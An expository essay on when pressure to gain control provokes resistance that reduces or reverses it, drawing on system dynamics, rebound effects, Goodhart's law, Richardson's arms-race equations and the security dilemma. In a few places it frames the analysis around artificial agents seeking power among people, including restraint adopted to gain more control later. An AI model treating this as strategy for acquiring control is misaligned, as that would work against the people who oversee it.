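# When Pursuing Control Increases Resistance, and How an Agent Could Tell

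## What it means for control to provoke resistance

Trying to control a situation sometimes provokes a reaction that leaves the controller with less control than before. For example, a state that arms for its own safety may lead its neighbours to ally against it, and a manager who tightens supervision may find that staff work less. Researchers in international relations, psychology, economics, ecology and engineering have studied such reactions. Artificial agents that seek power among people able to respond might provoke similar ones.

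Control is an agent's ability to bring a variable, or another actor's behaviour, to the value the agent wants. The agent may be a person, a ministry, an army or a machine. Pressure is how much the agent does at a given time to gain or keep control, whether by enforcing rules, using force, giving doses of a drug or seizing resources. Resistance is any response that reduces the effect of pressure, whether intended, like a rebellion, or unintended, like a bacterium surviving a drug.

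Most of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up two effects of more pressure. The direct effect is what more pressure achieves while everything else stays the same. The total effect is what it achieves once others and the environment have finished responding. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) describes a simulation of the world's population and economy in which the two effects differed. Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded the modelling field of system dynamics, halved the model's normal birth rate from 1970 onwards. Population fell at first, and the quality of life rose for thirty years. The easier conditions then pushed population up again, and a pollution crisis arrived at about the same date as it did without the birth control. Forrester wrote that a programme that would work with all else equal may largely fail "because other things will not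 remain equal".

Backfire is the extreme case, a total effect opposite in sign to the direct effect. More pressure then yields less control.

### A worked example

Let y be a quantity that the agent wants to be high, u the pressure it applies and r the resistance, with

y = 30 + u − r.

In each period, resistance r moves a fifth of the way from its current value towards 1.5u, where u is pressure. The direct effect of one extra unit of pressure is to raise y by one unit immediately. Once r has fully adjusted, resistance has risen by 1.5 units, so the total effect on y is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

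Suppose the agent has held u at 20 long enough for resistance to settle at 30 and y at 20. The table gives y after the agent either raises u to 30 or lowers it to 10 in period 0.

| Period | y with u raised to 30 | y with u lowered to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 27.0 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Long run | 15.0 | 25.0 |

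For four periods after the change, tightening appears to work and relaxing appears to fail, because the two paths don't cross the old value of 20 until period 5. An agent that reviews its policies after three periods will therefore keep the increase in pressure and undo the cut, and both decisions will be wrong. These mistakes come from the response time, which is how long resistance takes to build up or fade after pressure changes. Here resistance moves about half the distance to its new level in three periods.

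In the long run y settles at 30 − 0.5u, so this agent would do best with no pressure. That result follows from assuming a straight-line relationship, which keeps the arithmetic easy. In real cases, a little pressure may help while more hurts, or the reverse.

Forrester thought that in social systems, a policy that improves matters in the short run "usually" degrades them in the long run. He based this strong claim largely on computer models of companies, cities and the world, though the models do make the trap easy to see.

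The trap turns into escalation if the agent responds to each shortfall with more pressure. Suppose it wants y at 30. It raises u to 30, y reaches 30 but then slips to 27, and the agent adds three more units of pressure. If it goes on like this, pressure and resistance both grow by a tenth every period while y stays the same, because each unit of pressure eventually produces more than one unit of resistance. Forrester described such a loop in his model of a decaying city, where cheap housing drew in poor people faster than the district could find them jobs. Incomes fell, the district looked needier, and calls for more cheap housing grew. This result depends heavily on his assumption that people keep moving in until the district is no more attractive than anywhere else.

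### Reduced, cancelled or reversed

The same equation covers milder outcomes if the 1.5 in the example is replaced with a smaller number. At 0.5, raising u by ten raises y by ten at first, but y then settles only five above where it began, so resistance has reduced the gain. At exactly 1, resistance cancels the gain and y returns to where it began. Backfire occurs only above 1, where resistance reverses the gain and y ends lower than it began.

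Energy economists measure such responses by the rebound, the share of a forecast energy saving that is lost because people and markets respond to the more efficient product. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year and a better model that should save ten. If the owner uses the new model more because it is cheaper to run, and the extra use consumes one of those ten kilowatt-hours, the rebound is 10 percent. Above 100 percent, which economists call backfire, the response has wiped out the whole expected gain (Wallenborn, 2015). In the worked example, the rebound is 150 percent.

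The economist William Stanley Jevons suggested in 1865 that efficiency might backfire and raise industrial energy use. Gillingham and colleagues found that rebound clearly exists but found little evidence of backfire, though they left open how efficiency gains might affect later innovation. Since resistance is common but seldom leads to backfire in one of the fields that has studied it most closely, finding some resistance is a poor reason to expect backfire. Resistance also doesn't always harm people other than the controller. Someone who drives further in a more efficient car, for example, gets something from the extra miles.

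The sign of a total effect can also depend on where one draws the boundary. Between 1998 and 2005 the British government ran a randomised trial of killing badgers, which were suspected of spreading tuberculosis to cattle. According to *‘Big science’ in the field*, a history of the trial, the disease was 19 percent lower in cattle where teams had culled badgers across a whole area, and 29 percent higher in the surrounding land. If herds inside and outside started at equal risk, the overall result would be a rise of 5 percent with equal numbers of herds in each, but a fall of 3 percent with twice as many inside. The findings remain in dispute. *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses* (Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2024) uses a range of statistical models and again finds a high probability of harm in the neighbouring areas, while *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling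 on tuberculosis in cattle* (2024) disputes that the culls affected the disease in cattle at all.

### Aims that defeat themselves

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) called a theory T that tells people what to try to achieve "indirectly individually self-defeating" when, if someone "tries to achieve his T-given aims", those aims "will be, on the whole, worse achieved". His main example was the self-interest theory, which gives each person the aim that his own life go as well as possible. Parfit applied the definition only to certain people over certain periods. The length of time matters for control because, in the worked example, raising the pressure serves the agent's aim over four periods but defeats it over forty.

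Parfit distinguished two ways in which pursuing self-interest can backfire, and the same distinction applies to pursuing as much control as possible. In one, the harm comes from what the person does. For example, a man steals whenever he believes he will get away with it, but he is often caught. Parfit thought such cases not worth discussing, since the fault lies in the man's incompetence rather than in the theory of self-interest. A controller that overlooks a delayed response makes the same kind of mistake. Once it learns the total effect, it will lower u because it still wants control, so the backfire counts against its judgement and not its aim.

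In the other kind of case, the harm comes from the person's disposition, even if he never makes a mistake. Parfit imagined himself stranded in a desert at midnight, promising a stranger a large reward for a lift home. In his example, he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly. Paying would be worse for him once he was home, so the stranger can tell that he will not pay and drives on, leaving him in the desert for the night.

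A controller has the same difficulty if others respond to what it is disposed to do as well as to what it is doing. If it cut the pressure u to zero, the resistance r might hardly change, because everyone would expect the pressure to return as soon as it was useful to the controller, and then no choice of u would help.

Parfit argued that even here the theory does not fail on its own terms. Under the theory, people whose disposition harms them should acquire a different one if they can. By the same reasoning, some agents that aim for control should become less bent on it. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008), a reply concerned with ethics, objects that Parfit avoids the oddity only by moving the discussion from choosing acts to choosing dispositions. The objection has some force for control. If others can see that an agent has adopted restraint to gain more control later,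 they have little reason to relax. The advice works only for an agent that can really change and can let others see that it has.

Self-defeat can also be collective, which Adams (1989) explains in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* as the case where everyone's aims suffer if everyone follows the theory. For example, two rivals that both arm may each end up less safe, although either would be even worse off if it stopped while the other continued. This is not backfire in the sense defined above, because each side still gains something from its own pressure.

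### What can pass for backfire

Agents tend to press hardest where trouble is already growing, so opposition that would have come anyway can look as if the pressure caused it. Wolf control in the northern Rocky Mountains is a hard case to judge. In *Effects of Wolf Mortality on Livestock Depredations*, Wielgus and Peebles (2014) used records from Idaho, Montana and Wyoming for 1987 to 2012. Each additional wolf killed to protect livestock was associated with 5 to 6 percent more cattle lost to wolves the following year, but losses fell once more than about a quarter of the wolves were killed in a year. Wielgus and Peebles suggested that the surviving wolves might form more breeding pairs, and if so, the killing backfired.

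Poudyal and colleagues (2016), in *Wolf Lethal Control and Livestock Depredations*, added the calendar year and the previous year's cattle losses to a model of the same records and found a negative link between wolves killed and the next year's losses. Kompaniyets and Evans (2017), in *Modeling the relationship between wolf control and cattle depredation*, found a positive link again but attributed it to the growth of the wolf population. Montana had about ten wolves in 1987, and by 2012 the three states had more than 1,500. As wolves multiplied, they killed more cattle, and people killed more wolves in response. Wielgus and Peebles had tried to rule out that explanation by comparing each year's killing with the next year's losses, but a one-year lag does little to rule it out when wolf numbers, wolf killing and cattle losses all rise together for two decades. Kompaniyets and Evans have not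 settled the matter either, since their model uses statewide totals and a smooth time trend in place of the number of wolves. None of these studies isolates a change in wolf killing that was not itself a response to cattle losses.

Resistance that cancels a gain is harder to distinguish from ordinary difficulty. When a policy produces no net change, its direct effect may have been tiny, or the response may have cancelled a real gain. *Killing wolves to prevent predation on livestock may protect one farm but harm neighbors* (2018) examined what happened after the state of Michigan killed wolves in response to attacks on domestic animals between 1998 and 2014. The time until the next attack was unrelated to the number of wolves killed. The risk of another attack fell slightly in the immediate neighbourhood, rose by a similar amount across the surrounding township, an area about half the size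 of a pack's territory, and fell again over a still larger area. None of these differences was statistically significant. They may mean that killing wolves protected one farm and harmed its neighbours, as the title suggests, but the tests cannot rule out noise around zero.

The third source of confusion is gaming a measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had set out the year before. Only the adversarial mechanism requires somebody to exploit the measure. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will be disappointed even if nobody reacts to him, because height and skill are imperfectly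 related.

Pushing a measure higher can even harm the goal it stands for. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the gap between the measure and the true goal as a random quantity. If very large gaps are rare enough, a high score on the measure still indicates a high value of the goal, but if they are common, the highest scores come mostly from the gap. Pushing the measure further is then useless for the goal under a weak Goodhart's law and harmful under a strong one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this distinction to the training of general-purpose AI, where the training objective is at best a stand-in for what people want. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a harmless variety, in which the measure becomes less and less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum.

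The strong version resembles backfire, since more effort brings less of the goal. But in the strong version the optimiser moves into a bad region that was there from the start, whereas in backfire the pressure itself produces the response that does the damage. Backfire also doesn't require a faulty measure, since the agent in the worked example fails even though it reads y perfectly.

Gaming can occur alongside backfire, as it may have in Hanoi in 1902. Fearing plague, the French colonial authorities offered a bounty on rats, but paid for the tails alone to keep thousands of carcasses away from city hall. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, the historian told Marc Jason Gilbert (2018) that the daily count rose from 500 to over 20,000. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails and found rat farms in the suburbs. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a conversation with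 Ivan Franceschini, Vann said that people were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed, and that smugglers were bringing in more from all over northern Vietnam. This was clearly gaming, but the bounty backfired only if Hanoi ended up with more live rats than it would have had without it. The farms and smuggling make that possible, but a count of tails cannot confirm it.

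## The mathematics of pressure that backfires

A few lines of algebra show when a loop of pressure and resistance settles down and when it runs away. In continuous time, and with letters in place of its numbers, the worked example becomes

y = B + u − r

r′ = a(ku − r)

u′ = g(T − y)

where a prime marks a rate of change. B is the value of y with neither pressure nor resistance, which was 30 in the example. Each unit of pressure eventually provokes k units of resistance, and a sets how fast resistance gets there. In the example k was 1.5 and a was 0.2. The last line describes the agent. It adds pressure for as long as y falls short of its target T and withdraws pressure while y is above T, and g sets how strongly it reacts to a given shortfall.

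### Why a gentle agent still runs away

Putting the first line into the third leaves one equation for pressure and one for resistance:

u′ = −gu + gr + g(T − B)

r′ = aku − ar

Such a pair of equations settles from any starting point if two conditions hold. The coefficients −g and −a, through which u and r each slow their own growth, must have a negative sum, and here they always do. The determinant, which is the product of those two coefficients minus the product of the other two (g and ak), must be positive. Here it is

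ga − gak = ga(1 − k).

When k is below 1, the determinant is positive and y settles on its target. When k is above 1, the determinant is negative and the loop is unstable. A more cautious agent has a smaller g, which shrinks the determinant without changing its sign, so caution can slow the growth in pressure but not prevent it. With the example's numbers and a target of 30, pressure eventually doubles every 9 periods if g is 1, every 23 if g is 0.1 and every 149 if g is 0.01.

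The loop can also drive pressure down to zero. Suppose the agent starts where the worked example did, with pressure at 20 and y at 20, but wants y to be only 15. Because y is too high, the agent reduces pressure. Resistance then fades and y rises further above the target, so the agent reduces pressure again. This continues until no pressure is left and y stands at 30, the target that the agent in the worked example kept pushing y away from.

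Values of k just below 1 don't cause a runaway, but they greatly increase the pressure needed to hold y at its target. That pressure is (T − B)/(1 − k), so raising y by five units takes 10 units of pressure when k is 0.5 and 50 when k is 0.9.

The result depends on the agent accumulating pressure, which engineers call integral action. An agent could instead set its pressure in proportion to the present shortfall, so that u = g(T − y). That loop settles even when k is above 1, provided g is less than 1/(k − 1), which is 2 in the example. With g at 1 and a target of 40, pressure settles at 20, resistance at 30 and y at 20, which is where the worked example began. The loop is stable, but y stays ten units lower than if the agent had never applied any pressure, so stability doesn't prove that pressure is working.

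### A response that starts in the wrong direction

Engineers summarise how a system responds to an input by a fraction, the transfer function, whose top and bottom are polynomials in a variable s. For the effect of pressure on y it is

(s − a(k − 1)) / (s + a).

A zero of the system is a value of s that makes the numerator equal zero. Here the zero is at s = a(k − 1), which is positive whenever k is greater than 1. A positive zero is a right-half-plane zero, so called because it lies in the right half of the complex plane.

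A system with one such zero responds to a lasting change by first moving in the opposite direction from where it will end up. Hoagg and Bernstein (2007), in *Nonminimum-Phase Zeros*, give the example of reversing a car, where turning the wheel sends the front of the car to one side before it travels to the other. They also imagine a central bank that cuts interest rates. If output falls at first, supporters may abandon a policy that would have worked. If output rises at first and later drops below its starting level, the early success has misled everyone. The worked example follows this second pattern.

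An observer who sees one reversal can't tell from it where a system will end up. Hoagg and Bernstein show that a system with two positive zeros can move in the right direction, then the wrong one, then the right one again. Something similar might happen if resistance provoked a further response, such as a backlash against the rebels.

An input that grows at exactly the rate of the zero has no lasting effect on the output. In the example the zero is 0.1, so pressure that grows by about a tenth per period holds y in place, as it did for the agent that kept topping up its pressure. Hoagg and Bernstein also prove that the early gains and later losses cancel exactly if they are discounted over time at a rate equal to the zero. Someone who discounts the future by 10 percent per period would therefore be indifferent to the extra pressure. A more impatient agent would gain from it by its own valuation,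 even knowing that it would backfire, while a more patient one would lose.

Knowing the correct sign doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose the agent reverses its rule and cuts pressure when y is too low. Each cut lowers y before raising it, so a hasty agent sees a growing shortfall and cuts again. The reversed rule settles only if g is smaller than a, that is, if the agent corrects its errors more slowly than resistance adjusts.

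### When resistance comes from someone else's control

So far k has been just a number, but it can also come from another agent trying to control something of its own. Suppose Anna and Ben live in neighbouring flats with badly laid heating pipes. One step up on Anna's dial warms her flat by 1 degree and Ben's by 1.5, while one step up on Ben's dial warms both flats by 1 degree.

If Ben leaves his dial alone, a step up by Anna makes her flat 1 degree warmer. But if Ben likes his flat as it is, he turns his dial down by 1.5 steps to cancel the extra heat. That cools Anna's flat by 1.5 degrees, leaving it half a degree colder than when she started. The effect of her dial has changed from +1 to −0.5. Ben has nothing against Anna and may not even know what temperature she wants.

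The control engineer Edgar Bristol introduced a measure of this problem in 1966, the relative gain array. Each entry in the array is the effect of an action when the other controllers are passive, divided by its effect when they are active and hold their own variables perfectly steady. For Anna's dial the relative gain is 1/(−0.5) = −2. With two controllers the general formula is

relative gain = p₁₁p₂₂ / (p₁₁p₂₂ − p₁₂p₂₁),

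where p₁₁ and p₂₂ are the effects of each agent's action on its own variable, and p₁₂ and p₂₁ are the effects on each other's. A value of 1 means that the other controller makes no difference. Above 1, the other controller weakens the action, and below zero it reverses it. In the notation of the earlier equations the relative gain is 1/(1 − k), so it turns negative exactly when k passes 1.

The reversal depends on how strongly the other agent reacts. *Interaction*, a chapter from a control-engineering textbook, analyses a similar system in which the long-run effect of the first controller's action is (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the strength of the second controller's reaction. The effect is 1 when the second controller is idle, shrinks as c grows, reaches zero when c is 1 and is negative above that. An agent that tested its methods while everyone else was passive would therefore get the wrong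 sign for situations where c is above 1, however careful the test.

Bristol's measure began as a rule of thumb. According to Bland, Bristol's paper advised engineers not to let a controller act through a negative relative gain. Grosdidier (1986) later derived rigorous links between the array and the stability of the whole system. The reason for the rule, according to *Introduction to Multivariable Control*, is that a controller with integral action will become unstable if the long-run effect of an action can change sign depending on how others control their variables. For an agent that keeps adding pressure, this instability is the runaway described earlier.

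In a factory, the engineer can often fix the problem by changing which controller manages which variable. Anna and Ben, for example, could swap dials. If Anna then turned Ben's old dial up a step, her flat would still be a third of a degree warmer after Ben had used her old dial to restore his own temperature. Rival states and their opponents usually have no one above them to arrange a swap. The array is also limited as a diagnosis, because it covers only long-run effects and assumes that the other controllers fully succeed.

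### Two controllers that want different things

Anna and Ben care about different rooms, but conflict is more direct when two agents try to control the same variable. William Powers built a theory of behaviour on such cases. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, 2011) starts from a single feedback loop with two outside influences: a reference signal that sets the desired value, and disturbances that push the variable away from it. The loop acts to keep the variable near the reference despite the disturbances.

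If two such loops control the same variable but have different references, each loop's output disturbs the other, which acts to counter it. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), a commentary on Powers's 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, applies the idea to two people on opposite sides of a swinging door. When one pushes, the other feels the door move the wrong way and pushes back, and both push harder.

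Suppose a room at 21 degrees has a heater set to 24 and an air conditioner set to 18. Every period, each machine raises its output, measured in degrees of heating or cooling, by a tenth of its error. Both errors are 3 degrees, so each machine adds 0.3 degrees of output per period. After fifty periods, 15 degrees of heating offset 15 degrees of cooling, and the room is still at 21.

Powers argued that better control systems make such conflicts worse, and the example supports this. If both machines react twice as strongly, both outputs climb twice as fast and the temperature stays the same. If only the air conditioner reacts twice as strongly, the room cools by 1 degree, but both outputs now climb by 0.4 per period. Stopping can also be dangerous. If the air conditioner fails after fifty periods, nothing offsets the 15 degrees of heating, and the room jumps to 36 degrees.

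The determinant is exactly zero, so this conflict is on the boundary between settling and running away. The outputs grow linearly, not exponentially, and each agent eventually cancels the other's extra effort but does not reverse it. The growth ends when one machine reaches its maximum, and the stronger one then brings the room to its own setting. Pressure can therefore succeed in Powers's kind of conflict, though with great effort, for an agent with much greater reserves than its opponent.

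In an arms race, what each side wants depends on what the other has. Researchers in system dynamics, Forrester's field, call this standard pattern the escalation archetype. Each side compares its position with its rival's and acts to close the gap. If the rival didn't respond, this sensible correcting loop would stop once the side caught up. But closing one side's gap opens the other's, so the two correcting loops form a single self-reinforcing loop.

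### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, put this kind of loop into equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as

x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

where x and y are now the arms of two countries, and the other letters also take new meanings. The reaction terms k and l say how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The terms a and b stand for fatigue, the drag that a country's own arms place on further arming, and g and h are grievances that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

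The race settles if ab is greater than kl. If the second country gains one unit of arms, the first eventually adds k/a units, and the second then adds l/b units for each of those. Each unit therefore leads to kl/ab units after one round of reactions. The reactions die away if kl/ab is less than one and grow with each round if it is more than one.

The table shows how small changes in the reaction terms alter the outcome when both sides have fatigue terms of 0.5 and grievances of 1.

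| First country's reaction term | Second country's reaction term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Settles at 10 and 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Runs away |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Settles at 90 and 110 |

One country can thus stop a runaway race by reacting less, without any agreement. But it ends up 20 units behind its rival, and both hold many times more arms than in the race that settles at 10. The race also levels off very slowly, taking about 69 units of time to cover half the remaining distance to its final levels. If the unit were a year, people might watch both arsenals grow for a generation and reasonably conclude that restraint had failed.

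In Richardson's model, whether a race escalates is a separate question from whether arming backfires. The equations contain no measure of safety, so whether arming backfires depends on how a country judges its position. Suppose it judges by its own arms minus its rival's. In the race that settles at 10, a rival answers each lasting extra unit with 0.8 units, so arming still brings an advantage. In the race that settles at 90 and 110, the second country answers each such unit from the first with 1.2, so the first country's arming backfires even though the race is stable.

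Three countries can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable, as Smith notes. If every reaction term is 0.3 and every fatigue term is 0.5, any two countries would settle into a balance on their own, but three that all react to one another escalate without limit.

Delay can also destabilise the race. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) model countries that respond to earlier arms levels, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and building factories take time. They prove that this happens even when ab is greater than kl, if the delay is long enough. The critical delay is a third of what Hill had claimed in an earlier analysis. For the race that settles at 10, it is about 1.7 units of time by their formula.

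They conclude that past some reaction time "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". This is too strong, because the instability depends on their assumption that a country also responds late to the burden of its own arms. If each country responds to that burden at once and reacts late only to its rival, a race with ab greater than kl settles however long the delay.

### What the linear models leave out

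These equations and the worked example all assume straight-line relationships, and a curve can change the outcome. Suppose that resistance in the first model eventually reaches 0.025u² instead of 1.5u. More pressure then raises y in the long run until u reaches 20 and y reaches 40, and lowers it after that. An agent that starts without pressure and wants y at 38 settles there with about 11 units of pressure. An agent that wants 42 can never get there, so it keeps adding pressure past the peak, even as y falls. The excessive target causes this backfire, since the same agent would have been safe with a slightly lower one.

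Real runaways end when budgets run out or when people give in or start fighting. The equations describe how a runaway begins, but not how it ends. Richardson suggested that unlimited growth in arms could lead to war, but Smith observes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead, and the model does not include a decision to use force.

Richardson's model also leaves out foresight. He described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but a government that can predict its rival's response may decide not to build the weapon in the first place. Some weapons also become more effective per unit as a country acquires more of them. Smith explains that these increasing returns can create several levels of arms at which two rivals could settle, so an arms-control agreement might move them from a high level to a low one. Increasing returns may also push the weaker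 side towards different methods, such as terrorism, which a count of the same weapons on both sides would miss.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. Smith points out that exponential growth is weak evidence that rivals were reacting to each other, because domestic arms industries could produce it in each country separately, as could a shared response to a third country. Some scholars of weapons programmes reject the idea of action and reaction altogether and trace arming mainly to domestic causes.

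Attempts to estimate the equations have generally been unsuccessful, according to Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*. They found that Greek and Turkish military spending were linked over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's model requires. According to Smith, results can also change with the measure of military spending, the exchange rate used to compare countries and the other variables included, so researchers can keep searching until they find the answer they expected.

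India and Pakistan provided better evidence. Their military spending between 1962 and 1997 fitted a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction, but this seemed to break down after 1997, around when both countries became nuclear powers. If reaction terms can shift that much, even a good fit to past spending is little help in predicting whether the next increase in arms will level off or keep escalating.

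## The security dilemma, and telling fear from ambition

In Richardson's equations, each country reacts to its rival's arms at a fixed rate. Real governments react more or less strongly depending on what they think the arms are for, and they can seldom be sure. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the resulting problem the security dilemma. A group that fears attack gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours cannot tell whether protection is the only purpose, so they prepare for the worst, and the group ends up with more to fear. The historian Herbert Butterfield, who described the same problem at about the same time, stressed that people feel their own fear vividly but cannot feel the fear they cause in others, so each side assumes the other can see that it means no harm.

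*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines when the trap is severe and when it is mild. Robert Jervis pointed out that a householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but a government often cannot protect itself without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, which could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, British Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

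Jervis believed that arming can make a state less secure, and that leaders who don't know this will aim for more security than they can get, because they think they can always "play it safe" by adding arms.

He also described how gaining control can create a need for more control, even without a hostile response. States often seize land or resources beyond their borders to protect what they already have, and then have to protect the new possessions too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that whenever he discussed the defence of India, about every five years, he found that Britain had to guard a new area to protect the gateways to India, and that those gateways kept getting further away from India.

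### Offence, defence and whether they look alike

In Jervis's theory, two variables determine how strong the security dilemma is. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. Suppose two countries each spend just enough to offset the other's weapons, and those weapons work for both attack and defence. If it takes £1.50 of defence to offset £1 of attack, each response is larger than the last and the arms race escalates without limit, as it can in Richardson's model. If it takes only 50 pence, the responses shrink and the race dies out.

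The other variable is whether observers can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If they can, a government can protect itself without frightening others. Together, the two variables give four situations, which Jervis attributed partly to geography and partly to technology.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | The dilemma is at its worst, and even satisfied states act aggressively | The dilemma remains, but states can often be safe at the same time |
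| Postures look different | States can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor may still do well | The dilemma hardly exists |

Governments tend to judge this distinction in their own favour. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It said that Britain would gain a "defensive advantage" if it alone built one, while Russia would gain an "offensive advantage" by doing the same. If both built, they would spend a lot of money and be no better off. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

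Critics object that nearly all weapons serve both attack and defence, and that nobody can reliably measure the balance between the two. Before 1914, for instance, military planners believed that attackers had the advantage, and trench warfare proved them wrong. The political scientist Charles Glaser answers that it doesn't matter if both sides have the same weapons. He would compare how well attackers would do if both sides had a weapon with how well they would do if neither did. This keeps the concept usable, but governments still have to make a difficult estimate, often before anyone has used the weapon in a war.

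### Opposite remedies for the same act

Suppose a government enlarges its army and its rival then does the same. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations for the rival's response. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened, so threats frighten it further and reassurance would calm it. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious. It takes concessions as a sign of weakness and demands more, and only firmness will stop it. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, so a spiral can develop even if neither side makes a mistake.

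The rival's new army is only weak evidence of ambition, because a frightened rival would probably build one too. Suppose the government starts out thinking its rival is equally likely to be frightened or ambitious. It estimates that an ambitious rival would match its arms 90 percent of the time, and a frightened one 80 percent. When the rival does match them, the probability that it is ambitious rises only from 50 to 53 percent. After a second such episode, it is 56 percent.

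Now suppose the government wrongly believes that its own intentions are plain to all, and so expects a rival who wanted only safety to respond with arms just 5 percent of the time. The same behaviour then raises its estimate that the rival is ambitious to 95 percent after one episode and to over 99 percent after two. The government has become nearly certain of the rival's ambition without evidence for it, and each time it acts on that belief it will provoke more of the behaviour that seems to confirm it.

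Jervis found this reasoning in the US Senate hearings on the 1949 treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. He added that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. On that view, a Soviet objection was proof of Soviet guilt. Jervis traced such mistakes to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders fail to see that their arms may alarm others, so they also fail to see that others may be arming from fear.

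The opposite mistake, taking ambition for fear, can be worse. Many British leaders in the 1930s were ready to believe that Hitler wanted only to settle limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. Their policy might have worked well with a frightened Germany, but Jervis wrote that it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to Hitler.

Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for facing a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's military advantages and communicating resolve, but that with an insecure state the solution "is not so simple". A rival can also be both greedy and insecure. Firmness may then restrain its ambition but increase its fear, so a government would have to know which effect was larger as well as which motives were present.

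Threats can make a rival less willing to concede for reasons other than fear. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested how the public would react if its leader made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above its baseline when the leader justified backing down by the cost of conflict to China's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. It fell below the baseline when he backed down under American military threats. A leader who worried about public opinion would therefore find it harder to back down under threat, even if he did not fear attack.

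Several studies suggest that people lean towards the deterrence model before they look at the evidence. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, links intuitive thinking to retaliation and displays of resolve, and careful thought to diplomacy. Its evidence comes from an experiment on decisions under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign policy officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of the psychology of rivalry between the United States and China, reports that American observers also tend to explain ambiguous behaviour by the other party's character and neglect its circumstances. This inclines them to see ambition rather than fear.

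Having more power doesn't necessarily make people feel less threatened. In an American experiment, *The Damocles Delusion* found that rising power increased people's perception of threat compared with declining power. In American government documents from the Cold War, officials' sense of their country's power was also correlated with their sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The documents alone cannot show that feeling powerful made officials feel more threatened, since a growing threat may prompt officials to discuss their own strength, but the experiment suggests that it can. An agent that expects to relax once it has enough control may therefore be wrong.

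### What an ambitious rival would not do

Verbal reassurance is little help, since an aggressor can offer it too. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who modelled the problem mathematically, looked for costly signals, which are actions that a state seeking safety would take and an ambitious one would not.

Suppose a government can gain its neighbour's trust, which it values at 5, by withdrawing its tanks from a border. It loses 2 by withdrawing if it wants only safety, and 7 if it plans to invade. Only a government that wants safety would withdraw, so the neighbour can infer from a withdrawal that no invasion is planned. But if an invader valued trust at 9, because a trusting neighbour is an easy victim, it would withdraw too, and the neighbour could not tell the two kinds of government apart. The same would happen if the government could gain that trust by withdrawing only half the tanks,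 at half the loss, because an invader would then lose 3.5 to gain 5.

Glaser applied the same logic to the choice of weapons. A country with defensive aims can buy forces that hold ground well but take it poorly. It gives up little safety by doing so, while an aggressor would find the same limit hard to accept. The signal depends on Jervis's second variable, because other countries can learn little from a purely defensive force if it looks the same as an offensive one.

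In theory, peaceful states can always find signals that are costly enough to be credible but not too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes tested this claim experimentally in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*. Reassurance helped, but participants cooperated significantly less often than predicted, and success depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start. Costly signals therefore seem to work least well between rivals who start with little trust, and these rivals need reassurance most.

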